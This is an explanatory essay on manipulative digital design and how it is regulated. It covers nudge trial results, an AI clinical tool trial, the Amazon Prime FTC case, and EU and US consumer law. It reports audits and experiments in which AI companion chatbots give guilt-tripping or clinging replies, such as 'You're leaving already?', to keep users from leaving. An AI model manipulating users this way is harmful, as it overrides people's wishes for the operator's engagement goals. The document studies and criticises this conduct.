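In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining the complete records of two large American organisations that test nudges for governments, including unpublished trials. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. They attribute most of this gap to selective publication.

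A gain of 1.4 points can still be worthwhile when a letter costs almost nothing and goes to a million people, but it is too small to justify relying on a prompt as the main protection against a serious harm. These trials mostly tested letters, emails and similar messages rather than AI, so they don't show how well an alert written for one patient would work.

### Why better decisions may not show up in outcomes

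AI Consult may have improved care in the Kenyan trial by too little for a trial of that size to detect. About 20 in every 1,000 patients have a treatment failure, and many of these failures are unavoidable because some infections get worse whatever the clinician does. If errors cause half of the failures, and the tool prevents 13 percent of that half, in line with the fall in treatment errors in the first study, it would prevent 1.3 failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need well over 300,000 patients, more than thirty times as many as took part, to detect a difference that small reliably.

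On these assumptions, the trial's result was close to unavoidable, so it isn't strong evidence against the tool. The problem is worse for deaths and hospital admissions. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group had such an event, and simulations for the trial suggested that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

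Alternatively, the records may have improved more than the care did. A larger trial would separate the two explanations, as would a measure that is more common than death and doesn't depend on what clinicians write. For such a measure, Abaluck and colleagues offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not the health worker had ordered any, and so learned which patients the workers should have tested.

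After the AI's comments, workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infections among these patients. Two of these 42 tests were positive. The AI also led workers to drop 31 malaria tests. Thirty would have been negative, so dropping them saved money and did no harm. The remaining patient had malaria. The AI had advised confirming a positive test before starting that patient's treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the medicine.

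## Audits, enforcement cases and laws

A company that profits from steering its users has little reason to invite researchers to run a trial. Outsiders can still audit its product by using it as a customer would and recording what it does. An audit can show how common a design is, but not whether it harmed a particular user or what the company intended.

### How companion apps answer "goodbye"

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular companion apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two of the researchers judged which were emotionally manipulative.

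| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure, 37 percent, is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers it to 31 percent. De Freitas and colleagues had expected Flourish to let users leave without pressure because it is designed around wellness and mental health. It was also the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. But Chai sold extras and showed ads, and it still pressured users much less often than PolyBuzz did, so how an app makes money can't fully explain how often it pressures users.

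In about a third of the manipulative replies, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "Leaving already?" In others, it said it would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or acted out holding the user back.

The audit used only new, short conversations, so it doesn't show how an app responds to someone who has used it for a year. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so the company may not have written the lines. Many people also close the app without saying goodbye. About 13 percent of 25,658 conversations with three chatbots, including Flourish, contained a goodbye. If people said goodbye as often on the five commercial apps, a manipulative farewell would appear in about 5 percent of conversations. Heavy users would see more, because more than half of the longest conversations contained a goodbye.

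### Whether the replies keep people talking

De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, then had to say goodbye. Jessie replied with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines, and the participant could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Messages sent |
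|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care." | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

According to the paper's abstract, manipulative farewells raised engagement "by up to 14×", but only the number of messages rose that much. The time people stayed rose about sixfold at most, which amounts to 82 seconds.

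Curiosity and anger seemed to keep people talking, while guilt and enjoyment didn't. Fifteen minutes with a companion may be too short for guilt to work, so it might still affect people who have talked to the same one for months. Among the people who kept writing and whose conversations the researchers classified, three-quarters said again that they were leaving, and 43 percent answered politely, as they might have answered a person.

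Everyone who clicked "End Conversation" also saw a confirmation prompt, "Are you sure you want to end the conversation with Jessie?" Because every group saw it, the experiment can't show whether the prompt kept anyone in the conversation longer.

The experiment is good evidence that the lines hold people's attention, but weaker evidence that they override people's wishes. A message told participants that their required time was over and that they would now say goodbye, so they hadn't decided to leave themselves. Someone who stayed to hear the "one more thing" may have been happy to stay. A stronger test would ask people beforehand when they want to stop, measure how much longer they stay, and ask them the next day whether they minded.

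In another of the experiments, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated an imaginary app. They rated all five lines as more manipulative than a neutral one. On a 100-point scale, their intention to quit the app averaged 74 after the arm-grabbing line, 46 after the neutral one and 43 after "one more thing". The line that kept people longest therefore did not measurably raise their intention to quit. A regulator who waited for complaints would probably learn about the arm-grabbing line and miss the more effective one.

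### Scoring the language model itself

Other tests prompt the language model directly, without the app. *DarkBench* (2025) has 660 prompts covering six categories of dark pattern, including trying to retain the user, flattering the user and favouring the developer's own products. Other language models grade the answers. Such a test is cheap enough to repeat whenever a company releases a new model, and every company's model gets the same prompts.

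A *DarkBench* score depends on what the researchers chose to count. The paper acknowledges that its definitions and prompts may reflect its authors' biases, including their assumptions about how people use these systems. It also warns that someone could use the test to train a more manipulative model.

Manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict influence in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, so answers with a high score may not influence anyone. A product may also be unsafe even if its model scores low, because a companion app adds its own instructions, such as playing a jealous partner.

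### Amazon's Prime screens

Regulators can find out more than auditors because they can demand a company's internal documents. The best-known example is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case over Amazon Prime, a paid membership that cost $14.99 a month. The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people without their consent and knowingly making it hard to cancel. It began investigating in 2021 and sued in 2023, according to California Insider.

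One disputed screen had a button for declining Prime that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". This resembles confirmshaming, since it makes refusing sound foolish. The button also doesn't mention the subscription, so shoppers who think they are choosing a delivery option have less reason to look for a monthly fee.

To cancel Amazon Prime, customers reportedly had to click through five pages on a computer or six on a phone (EMARKETER, *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement with FTC over ‘deceptive’ Prime program*). Amazon employees called the process "Iliad", after the Greek epic about a long siege.

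A series of pages like this acts as a repeated confirmation prompt. Suppose each page makes 5 percent of the remaining customers give up on cancelling. Five pages would then stop about 23 percent of those who set out to cancel, and six about 26 percent. A reviewer who judged each page separately might find nothing wrong. Some of the people who turn back may have remembered a benefit they value, so the number who give up doesn't measure harm. The company could learn more by checking how many of them used the membership afterwards and how many tried to cancel again a month later.

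In internal documents, Amazon employees called subscription driving "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". According to Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members*, the agency alleged that executives rejected clearer screens between 2017 and 2022. Amazon changed the process in 2022, while under investigation. The quotations are strong evidence that some employees saw a problem, though the agency selected them to win a case.

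Amazon argued that its designs met or exceeded industry standards and that the process was clear to most customers, according to Fortune (2025). Even if both claims are true, there could still be a serious problem because, for example, a page that 90 percent of 100 million customers understood would mislead the other 10 million.

Amazon and the FTC settled in September 2025, just after the trial began. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, so the refunds average about $43 each, or just under three monthly fees. Fortune puts Amazon's subscription revenue at more than $44 billion. If that is a yearly figure, the whole settlement equals about three weeks of subscription revenue.

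Amazon also had to:

- give customers a clear button for declining Prime;
- state the price, the billing dates, whether the membership renews automatically and how to cancel it;
- let customers cancel by the method they used to sign up, without difficulty or delay;
- pay for an independent supervisor.

Amazon admitted no wrongdoing. Its spokesperson said that the company and its executives had "always followed the law", according to TheWrap's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Allegations*. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that Amazon said it had already made the required changes, in some cases years earlier.

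Because the case ended before a verdict, it doesn't establish how many pages are too many or whether the free-shipping button was unlawful by itself. The estimate of 35 million includes both people who never knew they had joined and people who knew but couldn't easily leave. The two groups may have had quite different losses, and some people in them presumably used the free delivery.

### What the laws turn on

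Like the philosophers' definitions, the laws differ in whether they turn on intent, hiddenness, effect or harm.

| Rule | Intent | Hiddenness | Effect on decisions | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Relevant, but not to the harm | Relevant | Required | Significant harm, actual or likely |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Not required | Relevant | Required | Not required |
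| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Not required | Relevant | Likely effect is enough | Not required |
| US unfairness doctrine | Not required | Relevant if it makes the harm hard to avoid | Not a separate test | Substantial injury, actual or likely |

The AI Act has the narrowest ban. It covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect. The ban might cover an AI companion that talks a depressed user out of calling a doctor, but would be unlikely to cover one that delays someone's bedtime by half a minute. A law-firm article on Mondaq concludes that chatbots face minimal obligations under the Act unless they are explicitly manipulative.

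Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans any interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions", even if the interface causes no harm. Its examples include repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made and making a service harder to leave than to join. These examples fit nagging prompts and the Prime cancellation pages well. However, the article applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or by data protection law, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains.

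The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers many of the prompts that steer consumers. Its general rule bans a practice that falls short of "professional diligence" and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. A regulator applying this rule doesn't have to show that consumers ended up worse off. The directive has separate rules for misleading and aggressive practices.

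A helpful recommendation also changes what people buy, so the meaning of professional diligence matters. A seller might say it tests its wording the way every other shop does. In a policy brief published by DSA Observatory (2026), scholars propose stating explicitly that a company breaches this duty if it exploits its advantage over consumers online. Results from the transaction test could also serve as evidence.

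Of the legal standards, US unfairness doctrine comes closest to an outcome measure. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss can count as substantial if it affects enough people. A confirmation nudge with a visible "Keep monthly" button would usually be hard to challenge as unfair, because customers can avoid the loss by clicking the button.

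In the Amazon case, the agency also relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. That law requires sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. These requirements apply even if the customer would have been glad to have the membership. Specific requirements like these are easier to enforce than a general ban on manipulation, but they cover only the practices that lawmakers thought of.

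Hidden influence alone does not violate any of these rules. The AI Act's ban on subliminal techniques is closest to the definition by Susser and colleagues, but it still requires significant harm.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply only 12 months after they enter into force.

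Article 10 of the proposal would ban interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The wording is close to the Digital Services Act's, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. Because of the word "likely", regulators would not have to prove that a design had deceived anyone. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements.

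An annex would ban ten designs in all circumstances, including deliberately complicated refusals and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. Under that ban, a shop could probably offer a yearly plan once but probably couldn't repeat the offer every week. A bank that warns a customer before each suspicious payment is different, because each payment is a new decision.

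The proposal also states that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a clarification of existing law. Companion chatbots' farewells don't sell anything directly, but if staying in the conversation is a transactional decision, the extra seconds in the Jessie experiment are relevant evidence.

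Article 17 mostly requires an off switch for features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and some AI interactions. According to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a leaked draft covered AI systems that use simulated relationships to prolong conversations. The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

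*Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports the Commission's argument that many adults like some of these features, such as language apps' streaks for daily practice. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, said the switch would have to be very visible. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in the European Parliament, fears another "stupid cookie banner" that people have to deal with whenever they open an app.

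Research on defaults supports the critics in one respect, since far fewer people will probably turn these features off than would decline to turn them on. But if most learners want streaks and only a few find them oppressive, turning streaks on by default may still give more people what they want, as long as those few can find the off switch.

Companies might also use confirmation prompts, such as "Are you sure you want to lose your 40-day streak?", to discourage people from using the off switch. Article 29 would ban interface designs that undermine compliance with these rules. A single factual warning that the streak will disappear seems fair, but a guilt trip or a third reminder would be harder to defend. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, worries that a company could cite its off switch to defend a manipulative feature, and she wants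 the law to rule out that defence.

The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the whole category of "addictive design". It argues that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that "excessive" use could describe any engaging book. The objection is strong against the word "addictive" but weaker against the rule, because people can use an app for longer than they want without having a disorder. But regulators then need evidence about what people wanted, which a record of how long they stayed doesn't provide.

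The Commission's estimate of the benefits is also uncertain. It expects its measures to prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, or about €30 per EU resident. This figure includes the value of lost time, so it depends heavily on how many of the hours people spend scrolling are counted as lost.

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would give children stronger protection. It would require companion chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and would extend this duty to many general chatbots. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. An audit of four-message conversations couldn't detect such a harm. Researchers would have to follow users for months and compare versions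 of the chatbot.

### Laws that require a prompt

The Digital Fairness Act would require companies to get a customer's active acceptance before turning a free trial into a paid plan, and to remind customers before renewals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The acceptance requirement is a compulsory confirmation prompt that also reverses the usual default. Customers who ignored the prompt would no longer pay for a service they may have forgotten, but they could lose one they wanted.

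California's SB 243, a companion chatbot law that took effect in January 2026, requires operators to show a notice at least every three hours during a continuing conversation when they know the user is a minor. The notice must suggest a break and repeat that the chatbot isn't human. Researchers dispute the value of this kind of reminder. Users can sue over violations without waiting for a regulator to act (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

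An operator complies with this rule by showing the notice, whether or not anyone takes a break. Violations are easy to prove because the rule doesn't depend on intent, concealment, effect or harm. But the reminder appears only after three hours, so a teenager who talked to a companion for two hours every night would never see it. The rule also doesn't stop a chatbot from replying "You're leaving already?" when the reminder prompts a user to say goodbye.

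Some companies added reminders on their own. Character.AI announced in late 2024 that it would notify users after an hour-long session. In August 2025, OpenAI began asking ChatGPT users during long sessions whether it was a good time for a break. Neither company seems to have published a trial testing whether the reminders led people to stop, or whether those who stopped felt better.

Twitter's warning had only a modest effect, which weakened with repetition. Break reminders may work better for people who have lost track of time, and worse for those who keep talking because they are lonely. Because these reminders work against a company's interest in longer sessions, it has little commercial reason to improve ones that people ignore.

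A company could test the reminder by randomly withholding it from some adult users, where the law allows. Session length would be a poor measure, because someone who closes the app after a reminder and reopens it ten minutes later has had two short sessions instead of one long one. Total time over several weeks would be better, along with users' own reports of how they slept and whether they spent as long on the app as they meant to.
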